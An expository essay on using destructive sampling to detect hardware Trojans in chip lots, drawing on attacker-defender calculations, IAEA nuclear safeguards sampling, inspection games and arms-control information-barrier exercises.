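When a factory process goes wrong, *K* depends on the process, and earlier lots give the buyer some idea of what to expect. An attacker, however, can choose a value of *K* at which sampling works badly.

### One altered chip

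If the attacker alters a single chip, the sample includes it with probability *n*/*N*, which is 5% in the running example. To raise that to 95%, the buyer would have to destroy 950 of the 1,000 chips, whereas destroying 57 is enough to detect a fault in 5% of the same lot with the same probability. A bigger lot doesn't help, since the buyer would have to destroy 9,500 chips out of 10,000.

A buyer who wants to detect a lone altered chip with probability *P* has to destroy a share *P* of the lot and can use only the rest. Each chip put into service therefore means buying

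1 / (1 − *P*)

chips. That is ten for 90% detection, 20 for 95% and 100 for 99%.

These figures assume perfect inspection. Otherwise the chance of detection is *d* × *n*/*N*, which cannot exceed *d*. If *d* is 0.95, the buyer has to destroy about 947 chips in every 1,000 to get 90% detection, and so buys about 19 chips, rather than ten, for each one used. Even destroying the entire lot would not achieve 99% detection.

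Destroying 90% of the chips may still be practical for a small and very important system. A buyer who needs 100 chips would order 1,000 and destroy 900. At the speed of Courbon's overnight scan, one microscope would take about ten and a half months to image one layer of each destroyed chip. A multi-beam microscope could do it in about 150 hours, which is less time than the quick acid preparation would take. At 99%, the buyer would have to destroy 9,900 chips to use the same 100.

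All this assumes that an adversary can alter one chip without altering its neighbours. This is harder for a foundry that prints every wafer through the same masks than for someone who handles finished chips.

### A 2008 argument about 5% sampling

Contributors to a cryptography mailing list argued about whether sampling can work against an adversary at all. The argument began when Metzger (2008), in *Designing and implementing malicious hardware*, recommended a workshop paper on malicious processors and admitted having no idea how to defend against them. Schneier (2008), in *Designing Processors to Support Hacking*, had reproduced the paper's abstract, which describes a login backdoor that gives an attacker complete access to a machine and needs only 1,341 extra gates.

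Another contributor, Jerry Leichter, suggested running the same work on chips from several sources and comparing the results, although the system would then be no faster than its slowest chip. Gerck (2008), in *Designing and implementing malicious hardware*, replied that comparing a random selection of outputs and chips would be enough, and that "a good guess is 5% sampling". This proposal would check the outputs of working chips without destroying any, but it raises the same question as destroying 50 chips in 1,000.

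Metzger answered, "Sampling will not work." Metzger argued that sampling theory assumes independent events scattered at random, and that an opponent violates both assumptions by behaving well almost all the time and attacking very rarely. On this view, only constant watching would give reasonable confidence, and even that might not be enough.

Leichter (2008) gave an example based on one of the attacks in the workshop paper. A chip waits for a particular 64-bit value to arrive in a network packet. An attacker sends that value once in the life of the system, and the chip copies an encryption key into an outgoing packet. The whole attack takes a few tens of instructions. Years of correct results beforehand would be no evidence against a secret trigger like this, although they would be good evidence against a random fault.

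Gerck replied that the events do not have to be random. Gerck also used a theorem of Claude Shannon's about communication over unreliable channels to argue that, with enough different chips to compare, a designer can make the error rate as close to zero as desired. Metzger objected that the theorem covers random noise and fails when an adversary produces the noise.

Gerck was right that the buyer's random draw supplies all the randomness the calculation requires, wherever the attacker places the alterations. Metzger's stated reason for rejecting sampling was therefore mistaken, provided that the attacker cannot predict the draw.

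But Metzger's conclusion holds whenever the misbehaviour is rare enough. A random check of 5% of outputs catches a single wrong output one time in twenty, even if the check also covers millions of correct ones. If an attack needed 20 wrong outputs, the same check would catch at least one of them 64% of the time. Gerck's 5% is a reasonable guess only for an attack that has to produce wrong outputs repeatedly.

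Metzger also had the stronger argument about Shannon. Codes that withstand deliberate errors exist, but they need a limit on how many errors the opponent can introduce. Gerck came closest to offering such a limit by remarking that independent channels are hard to compromise at the same time. That is plausible and a good reason to compare chips from different makers, but it doesn't explain why comparing 5% of their outputs would be enough.

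Destructive inspection avoids part of this problem, because the extra gates of Leichter's Trojan are in the silicon even if the Trojan never activates. But if few chips are altered, the sample may not include one.

### How many chips an attacker would alter

Altering more chips gives an attacker more chances to do harm but also makes detection more likely. The best number to alter depends on what the attacker wants. The figures below are worked examples, not results from a published study. They assume a lot of 1,000 chips, 50 of which are destroyed, and perfect inspection.

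Suppose first that the attacker wants as many altered chips in service as possible.

1. Each altered chip escapes the draw with probability 0.95, so all *K* escape with probability of about 0.95<sup>*K*</sup>.
2. If they all escape, the buyer accepts the lot and all *K* go into service. If any one is caught, the buyer rejects the lot and none do.
3. The expected number of undetected altered chips in service is therefore about *K* × 0.95<sup>*K*</sup>, or *K*(1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*K*</sup> in general.
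4. Going from *K* altered chips to *K* + 1 multiplies this number by 0.95 × (*K* + 1)/*K*. The factor is above 1 until *K* reaches 19, where it is exactly 1, and below 1 after that.

The exact formula gives 19 altered chips as the attacker's best choice, with an expected total of 7.1 in service. In general, the best number is about *N*/*n*, and the attack then escapes detection about 37% of the time. Doubling the sample to 100 halves the best number to about ten and the expected total to 3.5. If the inspector has only a 50% chance of recognising each altered chip in the sample, the best number is about 40 and the expected total is about 14.

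Most attackers would have a more specific aim. Suppose that 100 of the 950 remaining chips go into critical positions, where a single altered chip does all the harm the attacker wants, and that the buyer assigns chips to positions at random. Each altered chip then has a 5% chance of being in the sample, a 10% chance of reaching a critical position and an 85% chance of ending up somewhere harmless. The attack succeeds if no altered chip is in the sample and at least one is in a critical position. To find the probability, take the chance that the sample contains none, and subtract the chance that neither the sample nor the critical positions contain any:

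0.95<sup>*K*</sup> − 0.85<sup>*K*</sup>

This peaks at 0.40 when *K* = 10. So an attacker who knows the plan but cannot control where any chip goes still has a 40% chance of success. Altering only one chip would be much safer but succeed only 10% of the time.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the attacker needs altered chips in at least three of the critical positions.

| Chips altered | Sample catches at least one | Expected altered chips in service, undetected | Undetected success if one critical position is enough | Undetected success if three are needed |
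|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.95 | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 23% | 3.9 | 33% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 6.0 | 40% | 5% |
| 20 | 65% | 7.1 | 32% | 13% |
| 25 | 73% | 6.8 | 26% | 14% |
| 50 | 93% | 3.6 | 7% | 7% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 0.4 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

If the attacker needs altered chips in three critical positions instead of one, the best chance of success falls from 40% to 14%. The best number of chips to alter rises to about 25, enough that the sample usually catches the attack. A designer can create this requirement by having several chips do the same job and vote on the result, so that one altered chip cannot do the damage alone. For the buyer in the example, that would lower the attacker's chance more than destroying another 50 chips. With 100 chips destroyed and one critical position still enough, the attacker's best chance would be about 27%.

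Game theorists have studied hardware Trojans, but they usually model which Trojan the attacker inserts rather than which chips the attacker alters. In *Hardware Trojan Detection Game* (2017), the attacker picks a type of Trojan and the defender, who cannot test for everything, picks which types to look for. *The Seeker's Dilemma* (2024) lists related games that add testing budgets, human error or manufacturing split between factories. These games bear on *d* because they help an inspector decide which alterations to look for. They would support mixing inspection methods unpredictably, so that the attacker cannot rely on a blind spot. A buyer still has to work out separately what happens when the attacker alters only a few chips.

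### Destroying surplus chips or just not using them

A buyer who needs only 100 chips from a lot of 1,000 could instead pick 100 at random and throw the other 900 away uninspected. If one chip in the lot is altered, it has a 10% chance of going into service. Destroying and inspecting the other 900 doesn't reduce that chance, because inspection can find the altered chip only if it wasn't among the 100 picked.

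Inspecting the surplus chips reduces the risk when more than one chip is altered. With two altered chips, discarding the surplus uninspected leaves a 19% chance that at least one goes into service. If the buyer inspects all 900 surplus chips, an altered chip goes into service only when both are among the 100 chosen, which happens 1% of the time. With ten altered chips, the chance is about 65% without inspection and less than one in a billion with it. If the masks are at fault, discarding chips gives no protection.

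The buyer can also destroy some of the surplus and set the rest aside. Destroying 50 and setting aside 850 gives the same probabilities as the example with 100 critical positions, so the attacker's best chance is 40%. That chance falls as the buyer destroys more chips, until it reaches 10% when 450 have been destroyed. At that point, altering two chips is no better for the attacker than altering one, and destroying the other 450 would not lower the chance further.

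It would, however, make the buyer more likely to learn of the attack. Inspecting 450 chips reveals a lone altered chip 45% of the time, and inspecting 900 reveals it 90% of the time. A buyer who discards the surplus never finds out, and the attacker can try again with the next lot. But discarding works equally well against alterations that no inspection can detect, such as a swap between two cells with identical vias. If *d* is zero, destroying a chip protects the buyer only as much as discarding it.

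### How nuclear inspectors set their samples

Nuclear inspectors have faced a strategic opponent for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not secretly taking nuclear material from civilian plants to make weapons. A plant may hold thousands of containers, and the inspectors can measure only some of them. The operator may have removed material from a few containers and falsified the records to hide it.

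The IAEA's safeguards glossary separates the two ways to miss a falsified item, just as a chip buyer should. The selection probability is the chance that the sample includes at least one falsified item, and the identification probability, like *d*, is the chance that the measurement then shows it to be false. For the sample size, the agency uses the formula

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*<sup>1/*D*</sup>)

where *β* is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion and *D* is the smallest number of items that would yield the amount of material the inspectors are worried about. To find *D*, they divide that amount by the average content of an item and round up. The formula comes from setting (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*D*</sup>, the approximate chance that all *D* items escape the sample, equal to *β* and solving for *n*.

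The approximation errs on the safe side. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr found that the exact answer is either the same or up to three items smaller. For a lot of 1,000 and a 5% chance of a miss, the formula gives:

| Items the diverter must falsify (*D*) | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 2 | 777 |
| 5 | 451 |
| 10 | 259 |
| 20 | 140 |
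| 50 | 59 |

The first row of the table again covers a single altered chip. Nuclear inspectors can usually assume that more items have been altered, as in the lower rows. A statistical manual from the IAEA (1982) gives the example of a fuel plant with 12,000 containers of low-enriched uranium, each holding 20 kg. The amount of concern is 1,500 kg, so a diverter would have to empty 75 containers, and a sample of 470 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If emptying one container were enough, the inspectors would need to check 11,400 for the same chance. In the manual's plutonium example, the diverter needs 8 kg from 360 containers that hold 0.375 kg each, so he would have to empty about 21, and a sample of 48 is enough.

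The diverter could also take a little from many containers, hoping that each shortfall is too small for a quick test to detect. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, by Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, describes how the agency allows for this. The analysts assume that the diverter will choose the number of falsified items that makes detection least likely. They calculate the probability of detection for many numbers of falsified items, from a few empty containers to many slightly short ones, and report the lowest probability.

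A diverter who takes less from each item must falsify more items, which makes them easier to find with a small number of accurate measurements. If a quick test at the uranium plant missed any shortfall below 20%, the diverter would have to tamper with 375 containers to stay under that limit, and 96 accurate measurements would be enough for the same 95%. Chip inspection has no such trade-off, because a Trojan made of two swapped cells is far harder to see than one with a thousand extra gates but doesn't have to be put in more chips.

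The nuclear method gets weaker when each item holds a lot of material. Bevill and colleagues work through an example with invented numbers that they call representative of real calculations. A plant has 500 cylinders of enriched uranium, each containing 60 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The inspectors make 44 measurements, and the diverter needs 75 kg. Taking nearly all the material from one cylinder carries an 8.8% chance of detection (44/500). The diverter still needs more, and the safest source is the plant's depleted uranium, which raises the overall chance of detection to 11.2%.

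When a single item matters, inspectors check a large share of the items. In Avenhaus and Krieger's example of 100 seals at a store for spent nuclear fuel, an inspector has to check 84 for a detection probability of five-sixths and 50 for one-half, which matches the rule for a lone altered chip. This is practical because checking a seal takes five minutes and leaves the fuel in place. A chip buyer who wanted a five-sixths chance of detecting one altered chip among 100 would have to destroy 84 of them.

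According to the 1982 manual, a diverter who can take material from several parts of a plant gains nothing by spreading the theft as long as inspectors cover every part equally well. If they are less thorough in one part, the diverter will go there. In the manual's example, the diverter takes 60% of the amount of concern, and the normal plan has a 17% chance of missing it. If the inspectors accept a 50% miss rate in one part instead of 5%, the chance rises to 66%, however careful they are elsewhere. A chip buyer who receives many lots makes the same mistake by sampling large lots heavily but giving small urgent orders only two or three tests.

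The manual also compared its simple formula with a full game-theoretic solution, in which the diverter picks the best way to falsify records and the inspector picks the best response. The sample sizes were nearly identical: 479 instead of 470 for one group of items, 477 instead of 475 for another, and no change for the rest. A buyer can therefore use the simple formula to plan for the worst case.

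### Deterrence and announced plans

The IAEA commonly aims for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%. A 20% chance of detection would be useless for certifying that nothing is missing, but it might deter a country that fears being caught.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simple condition for this. Let *G* be what the violator gains from an undetected violation and *L* what the violator loses if caught, compared with behaving honestly. If a violation escapes detection with probability *β*, the expected return is *βG* − (1 − *β*)*L*. Honesty pays better when

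*β* < 1 / (1 + *G*/*L*)

With a 20% chance of detection, the loss has to be more than four times the gain. At 5%, the chance of catching a lone altered chip, it has to be more than 19 times the gain.

Avenhaus illustrates the same logic with ticket inspections on public transport in Munich. Passengers have no reason to dodge the fare if the chance of an inspection multiplied by the fine at least equals the fare. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, checking one passenger in twenty is enough. Munich's real fares and fines roughly fitted the theory, but the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that one reason was that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets, which made the inspections less random than the model assumed.

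An attacker who cannot choose where an altered chip goes is easier to deter, because most altered chips are of no use to the attacker even when they escape detection. In the example with 100 critical positions, an attacker who alters one chip succeeds 10% of the time and is discovered 5% of the time, so the attempt becomes unattractive if the loss from discovery is twice the gain from success. The same loss deters an attacker from altering more chips.

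If the penalty is weaker, so that the attacker's loss from being caught equals the gain from success, the best choice in this example is to alter four chips instead of ten. That attack succeeds 29% of the time, down from 40%, but testing the sample also detects it less often, only 19% of the time.

*L* is hard to estimate for a chip attacker. A foundry caught altering chips could lose most of its customers. A foreign intelligence service working through one of the foundry's employees would lose much less, particularly if the buyer could not tell who had made the change, and it might gain enormously from disabling a weapon in wartime. Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge that analysts can often estimate such gains and losses only roughly. They also quote the statistician Carl Bennett, who said "They are looking for a technical solution of a political problem" about officials who wanted one detection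 rate to deter countries with very different motives.

The buyer can choose a good plan without knowing these gains and losses, though they determine whether the plan deters anyone. In many of the games that Avenhaus and Krieger analyse, the inspection strategy that works best against a cheat is also sound when the other side is honest.

Announcing the plan in advance does the buyer little harm. In the calculations above, the attacker already knows *n*. In a game where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, each side can announce its strategy, including the probabilities it will use, without doing any worse. Avenhaus and Krieger add that announcing the plan usually changes nothing if inspectors sometimes miss violations but never raise false alarms.

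False alarms give the buyer a reason to announce its inspection plan. Suppose the buyer decides for each lot whether to inspect it. If the supplier is honest, inspection only adds expense, including the expense of investigating false alarms, so the buyer is tempted to skip it. A supplier who expects that may start cheating, which makes inspection worthwhile again. In Avenhaus's version of this game, some cheating always continues.

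The remedy is for the inspector to credibly promise to inspect every time, at a stated level of sensitivity. If the test is sensitive enough, the other side's best response is to comply. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership and argue that it suits inspectors because they can credibly announce a plan and stick to it, whereas someone who intends to cheat cannot. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, likewise found that telling the other side the procedures leads it to act legally under reasonable assumptions.

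A chip buyer could make such a promise by writing the sample size and inspection method into the contract and paying for the laboratory time in advance. The promise should include a fixed procedure for resolving alarms. Avenhaus and Canty (1996), in *Attributes Sampling*, note that inspection also certifies honest behaviour. A supplier gets little benefit from this certification if dust on a chip can lead to an accusation.

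The buyer should announce the sample size but must keep the choice of chips unpredictable. *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness* (Rescorla, 2009) describes the equivalent problem in checking votes. The attacker picks some units to falsify, the auditor picks some to examine, and the attacker wins if the auditor examines none of the falsified units. Auditors often generate their selection with a computer program or a table of random numbers, starting from a small random number called a seed. Having few possible seeds limits the number of possible samples, which gives the attacker an advantage.

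If the chip buyer's program starts from a two-digit seed, it can produce only 100 different samples. Any given chip has a chance of about 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 0.6%, of appearing in none of them, so about six of the 1,000 chips can never be selected. An attacker who has the program and knows how the buyer numbers the chips could alter one of those with no risk of detection. Rescorla considers dice too expensive for large election audits, but they would suit a single lot of chips. After the supplier has handed over the lot and the buyer has numbered every chip, the buyer can select the sample by rolling three ten-sided dice a little over 50 times.

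## Shared masks, mixed lots and custody after selection

If the buyer rolls dice to choose which 50 of the 1,000 chips to destroy, an attacker can't predict the choice. A buyer who also knows which chips came from the same mask, wafer or shipment can draw a better sample, because those chips may share an alteration. After the draw, the buyer has to guard the other 950, because inspecting the sample can't detect a chip that someone swaps later.

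### Alterations that come in groups

Sampling is least likely to detect an alteration when only one chip has it, but an attack inside a factory usually affects many chips. If someone alters the layout file or changes every die on a mask, every chip in the lot has the alteration, and inspecting one chip thoroughly can reveal it.

Other attacks affect only part of the lot. The machine that prints a wafer exposes it one patch at a time, and each patch may contain several dies. An attacker who changes the mask pattern for one of those dies alters the chip at that position in every patch. Someone who switches masks for one production run alters only the wafers in that run. A corrupt packaging house could substitute one batch, and a thief with access to a delivery could replace one shipment.

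Suppose the lot comes from ten wafers with 100 usable dies each, and the mask prints four dies at a time. The packaging house seals the chips in 20 batches of 50, and 20 finished chips miss the main delivery and arrive later. For each group of chips, the table gives the chance that a sample of 50 includes an altered chip if the attacker alters every chip in that group.

| Where the alteration is | Chips altered | 50 drawn at random from the whole lot | 50 spread across the groups |
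|---|---|---|---|
| Every die on the masks | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| One of four die positions | 250 | over 99.99% | 100% |
| One wafer | 100 | 99.6% | 100% |
| One packaging batch | 50 | 92.8% | 100% |
| The late shipment | 20 | 64.5% | 100% |
| One chip | 1 | 5% | 5% |

The buyer can usually cover all these groups with the same 50 chips by taking five from each wafer, two or three from each packaging batch, about a dozen from each die position and at least one from the late shipment.

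When chips are small, a mask prints more of them at a time, so a sample needs more chips to cover every die position. If a mask prints 100 dies at a time, an alteration at one position affects only ten of the 1,000 chips. A random sample of 50 chips would include an altered one 40% of the time, and a sample of 50 chips from different positions would include one 50% of the time. Taking one chip from each of the 100 positions would guarantee an altered chip in the sample, whereas a random sample of 100 chips would include one about 65% of the time.

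An attacker who uses this method also risks being caught during defect inspection. Factories commonly compare neighbouring dies on a mask or wafer, so a change at one position would stand out unless the people doing that check were involved.

### Spreading the sample

Statisticians call a sample spread across groups in this way a stratified sample. For each group, the hypergeometric formula gives the chance that the sample misses every altered chip. Multiplying these chances gives the chance of missing every altered chip in the lot. If the attacker altered every chip in a group, taking one chip from that group makes the product zero.

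The advantage nearly disappears when an attacker alters only a few chips in each group. Suppose ten chips are altered and the buyer samples five from each wafer. If all ten are on one wafer, the buyer catches at least one 41.6% of the time. If there is one on each wafer, the chance is 40.1%, slightly worse than the 40.3% for a simple random sample. Spreading the sample across wafers therefore barely lowers the chance of detection at worst, but an attacker who can scatter the altered chips can remove most of the benefit.

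Inspection errors also matter more when the buyer takes few chips from a group. If the buyer inspects one chip from the late shipment and *d* is one half, the chance of catching a shipment-wide alteration is 50%. Inspecting five chips from an altered wafer would give a 97% chance of catching the alteration if misses are independent, but a systematic miss would affect all five chips.

When chips come from separate suppliers, the buyer needs to destroy more than one from each. Suppose 900 chips come from one supplier and 100 from another. A proportional sample takes 45 and five, so if 10% of the smaller supplier's chips are altered, the sample has only a 41.6% chance of including an altered one. If the buyer instead treats the deliveries as separate lots and wants a 95% chance of catching a 10% alteration rate in either one, the buyer must destroy 28 chips from the large delivery and 25 from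 the small one, or 53 in all.

This destroys many chips when there are many groups. With 20 date codes of 50 chips each, the same assurance for every date code would require 22 chips from each, or 440 in total. A buyer who can spare only 50 chips could take one from every date code and the other 30 from those that seem riskiest, such as chips that passed through a broker. An attacker may guess where the buyer will look hardest, so some of the 30 should come from the lot as a whole.

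### Knowing which chips belong together

To draw such a sample, the buyer needs records showing which masks printed each chip, its wafer and position on the wafer, its packaging batch, and everyone who has held it since. The records must include the masks because a factory may replace worn masks or use duplicate sets, so one lot can contain chips printed with different masks.

The date code printed on the package usually gives the year and week of packaging. One week's output may include chips from several wafers, so the code is a poor way to tell which wafer a chip came from. Some chips also store an electronic identity number that the manufacturer can match to a wafer and a position on it.

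Much of this information comes from the parties under suspicion. A foundry that alters one wafer could label that wafer's chips as coming from the other nine. The buyer would then no longer be certain to catch the altered wafer, but would still have about the same 99.6% chance as with a simple random sample, if the chips in each group were chosen at random.

Counterfeiters falsify markings too. In 2014, Peter Picone, a parts dealer in Massachusetts, pleaded guilty to trafficking in counterfeit chips, some of them for the US Navy's nuclear submarines. According to the Justice Department, tests by the Navy and a contractor showed that someone had resurfaced the chips, changed their date codes and added false markings. The same treatment can make parts from different sources look like one production batch.

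Someone who mixes counterfeits into a lot may also choose where to put them. If 100 of 1,000 chips are counterfeit, a random sample of 50 will almost certainly include at least one, wherever they are. But a buyer who samples only the ends of a reel will miss counterfeits placed in the middle. The buyer therefore has to number every chip in the lot and take the ones whose numbers are drawn at random, even when this means cutting open the packaging.

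A buyer who took delivery of whole wafers could see which dies shared a wafer and where they sat on it, without relying on a label. But the chips would still have to be packaged after the sample was drawn, so the sample would provide no evidence about anything that happened during packaging. Sampling finished chips covers packaging but makes it harder to establish which wafer each chip came from.

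### Is it hard for a factory to alter only some chips?

Ordinary production helps the buyer because it copies the same pattern onto every wafer. Dorschel and colleagues point out that one person with access to the files could swap standard cells, and normal production would carry the change through without anyone else's help. This is the easiest attack for an insider, but it alters every chip. They argue that changes to the masks or the process often require noticeable departures from standard practice or more accomplices.

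Altering a single wafer requires at least one extra mask, and usually several, because swapping a cell changes more than one layer. Someone then has to load those masks for the chosen wafer and put the originals back for the rest. The factory's control system would normally record both changes. The attacker might have to falsify those records and explain the extra masks, and every person involved could expose the plot.

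Even then, one altered wafer in the running example contains 100 altered chips, and a random sample of 50 would almost certainly include at least one of them. To reduce the number to ten, the attacker would have to remove 90 of them after the wafer is cut up, replace them with unaltered dies from a spare wafer and scatter the remaining ten among the batches. This would also require more false records and probably an accomplice in packaging.

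Ashok, Turner and colleagues take the opposite view in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning on Quantum Diamond Microscope Magnetic Field Images* (2022). They argue that destroying a few chips cannot clear a whole batch, because a foundry may pay for separate masks if it expects to gain more than they cost. Their example is a bank that orders at least 100 chips for the smart cards its customers use to log in. A foundry employee alters a small share of the chips and later exploits the cards that contain them. The attacker doesn't need to know which customers have those cards, because the attack can start automatically in every altered chip.

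An attack like this would justify the expense, since any customer's account might be worth robbing. The same reasoning applies less well to weapons, because an attacker who needs an altered chip in one particular missile gains little from ten that end up in training equipment, and usually can't control from the foundry where the chips go.

Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015), in *TPAD*, likewise criticize destructive testing as effective only when an attacker has altered a high proportion of chips, such as many on one wafer. But if an attack inside a foundry tends to alter whole wafers or lots, sampling is good at catching it.

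None of the three papers measured how likely a factory would be to notice selective alteration. Dorschel and colleagues left most mask and process changes out of their threat model, partly to keep the problem manageable, and Ashok and colleagues illustrated their claim with an invented scenario. The cost argument is persuasive when a few employees are acting against their employer. If the foundry's management or government is behind the attack, it can order the extra masks and control the records. The cost may also matter little to a state trying to disable another country's weapons.

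### Swapping and interception

An attacker who waits until the chips leave the factory doesn't have to interrupt production or recruit factory staff, and can replace as few chips as they like. The replacement could already contain a Trojan, so this attack would remain possible even if Ashok and colleagues are right that nobody can insert one into a chip after packaging.

Unless the attacker can divert altered chips from the original factory, making a substitute means copying the design, making a separate set of masks and finding a factory to produce the copy. This could cost more than altering a few wafers, though a country with its own chip industry could do it away from the buyer's supplier. A copy made on a different process would probably look wrong all over under an SEM, but the buyer would notice only if they happened to inspect it. Electrical screening of every unit might also expose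 a crude copy.

There is good evidence that intelligence agencies intercept equipment in transit. An internal newsletter of the US National Security Agency (NSA) from June 2010 described how staff diverted servers and routers on their way to surveillance targets, installed implants, repackaged the equipment and sent it on. The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the document in 2014, along with a photograph of staff opening a Cisco box. Cisco later began shipping some equipment to decoy addresses to hide which customers it was for.

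In an earlier case, in 1984, the NSA brought equipment back from the American embassy in Moscow, X-rayed it and found a Soviet bug inside an IBM typewriter. Investigators eventually found bugs in 16 typewriters from the embassy and the consulate in Leningrad. The Soviet Union had not needed to alter IBM's production line, and checking a few typewriters from the factory would have revealed nothing.

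The two cases show that states have been willing to tamper with selected pieces of finished equipment. Interception lets the attacker choose the customer, which someone at a foundry often cannot do. Neither case involved altered chips hidden in a delivered lot, so they don't show how common that attack is.

How much a clean sample should reassure the buyer therefore depends on which attack seems more likely. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has tampered with the lot. If there was tampering, the buyer thinks there is a 90% chance that the attacker altered the masks and a 10% chance that they swapped one chip before delivery. Fifty clean, perfect inspections rule out altered masks and reduce the chance of tampering to about 1%. If the 90% and 10% are reversed, the same result reduces it only to 8.7%.

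Both calculations assume that any swap happened before the draw. Testing cannot reveal a later swap, whether the sample is 50 chips or 900.

### Picking one copy to use and another to check

Arms-control specialists have worked on a similar problem. Inspectors verifying the dismantlement of nuclear warheads need to measure the warheads' radiation, but detailed measurements could reveal how the warheads work. The usual solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement and shows only a green or red light. After the device has measured a real warhead, the host country cannot let the inspectors examine it because it may have stored secrets, and this gives the host a chance to rig the device.

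MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, a 2010 paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describe a way around this:

1. The host presents several supposedly identical copies of the device or one of its components.
2. The monitoring party picks one or more at random for the measurement.
3. It also picks one or more at random to take home and examine.
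4. If the copies are identical, checking one is as good as checking the other.

The monitors can take as long as they need to dismantle the second copy in their own laboratory. Similarly, the chip buyer destroys 50 chips to check them and uses the other 950.

The fourth step assumes that the copies are identical, which a dishonest host would try to prevent. Random selection makes cheating risky but does not ensure that the copies match. Suppose the host offers ten copies, and the monitors use one and examine one. A host who rigs five has a 28% chance that the monitors use a rigged copy and examine a sound one, but also a 50% chance of being caught. If the monitors examine all nine copies they don't use, the host's best choice is to rig just one, which succeeds 10% of the time.

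MacArthur and colleagues warn mainly about what happens after the selection. The check is valid only if neither copy has changed since then, and the monitors must be able to establish this for both. They call this continuity of knowledge, which for a chip means unbroken custody. It is especially difficult when the device in use is a large machine inside the host's facility, far from the border. They note that random selection makes the limits on time and access easier to deal with but makes custody harder, although people often regard it as a "panacea".

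The team suggested building the equipment from modules, so that monitors could take one module home instead of a whole machine. Their example was a neutron detector made of six slabs. Smaller modules are cheaper to duplicate and easier to transport, but very small ones are easier to lose track of. Chips are an extreme case, because hundreds of identical ones fit in a box and someone could swap one in seconds.

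*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) expanded the idea into a six-step procedure. The two sides design the equipment together. The host checks several copies for leaks of secret information, and the monitors then choose which to use and which to take away. The monitors examine their copy at home, both sides test the device chosen for use, and the inspection follows. Any spare copies stay under a joint seal.

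Under the procedure, the host has to guard the working device from the time it finishes its own checks until the inspection. The monitors have to track that device from the moment they select it, and the other copy until it reaches their laboratory. The paper acknowledges that this can be cumbersome and expensive, and that how to carry out random selection in practice is not well understood. It also assumes that both countries want the agreement to work, which a chip buyer cannot assume about a saboteur.

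The chip buyer has the big advantage of owning the chips and being able to lock them away on their own premises, but both the sample and the rest of the lot still need protection. An attacker with only 50 genuine chips could swap them for the 50 sampled chips on the way to the laboratory, and the lot would pass even if the attacker had altered all the others. To prevent this, the buyer's own staff could record each chip's identity at the draw, seal the samples and carry them to the laboratory.

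The other 950 chips may need protection for decades. They go to a company that mounts them on circuit boards, then perhaps to a weapons plant, a depot and a repair shop. If the buyer loses track of them before assembly, destroying another 50 could reveal a large substitution but would catch a single swapped chip only 5.3% of the time. Once the chips are in equipment, taking another sample means taking working boards apart.

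### Seals and shared equipment in the UK–Norway exercises

Norway and the United Kingdom tested some of these ideas in a joint project that began in 2007. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a nuclear-armed country dismantling a bomb and Britain played the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. The two countries described the exercise to a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010).

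The two countries designed the information barrier together and built one prototype each. They used standard commercial parts and made the electronics easy to inspect for unauthorised changes. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module, then examine the one removed. Afterwards they could examine every module except the one that had processed the secret data. A cheating host would most want to alter that module, so the inspectors would have to rely on copies they had checked beforehand.

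The exercise tested custody of the bomb much more thoroughly than custody of the equipment. The host supplied all the instruments used in the dismantlement area, and the inspectors did not authenticate them. The two sides only pretended to carry out the checks and custody procedures for the instruments, though their report called these procedures vital.

The inspectors secured rooms and containers with seals supplied by the host, to which they added glitter in adhesive. The glitter settles in a random pattern that is hard to copy. The inspectors photographed each seal when they applied it and again later, then switched rapidly between the two pictures to spot any difference. This worked well, but some seals peeled off painted walls, others were in places that were awkward to photograph, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal satisfactorily. The two countries thought the seals might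 be adequate for a short time, but that a host with a state's resources could exploit any weakness over a longer period.

A chip buyer could seal a box of 950 chips in the same way, and a box is much easier to seal than a vehicle. Maintaining custody is harder each time a factory opens the box to use some of the chips. The exercise also exposed a limit that better seals would not remove. The inspectors were confident that they had followed the declared object throughout the dismantlement, but they could not prove that it had been a real bomb of the declared type. An intact seal on the buyer's box would likewise show that nobody had swapped the chips since the draw, but any chips altered before then would still be inside.

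The equipment problem remained difficult after several more years of work. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the device could by then check whether plutonium contained more than an agreed proportion of one isotope, but still calls it a research tool. The report describes authenticating such equipment, and keeping custody of it afterwards, as "elaborate and time-consuming". Designing the device together helped both sides trust it, but a customer buying chips from a commercial foundry rarely has that much access.

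Another proposal, *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, has the host supply the hardware that handles the secret measurements and the inspectors supply the program that runs on it. Each side also provides its own hardware for displaying the result. The host then cannot rig the program, but the host's chips could still contain Trojans.

### A processor older than its purpose

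*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) proposes avoiding modern chips. Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor.

They gave two reasons to trust the processor. It is so limited that it leaves little room for a hidden program or switch. It is also implausible that a manufacturer planted a Trojan more than 40 years ago to defeat a device nobody had yet designed, and that nobody has found it since. The second reason relies on when the chip was made, so it doesn't require inferring anything from a sample.

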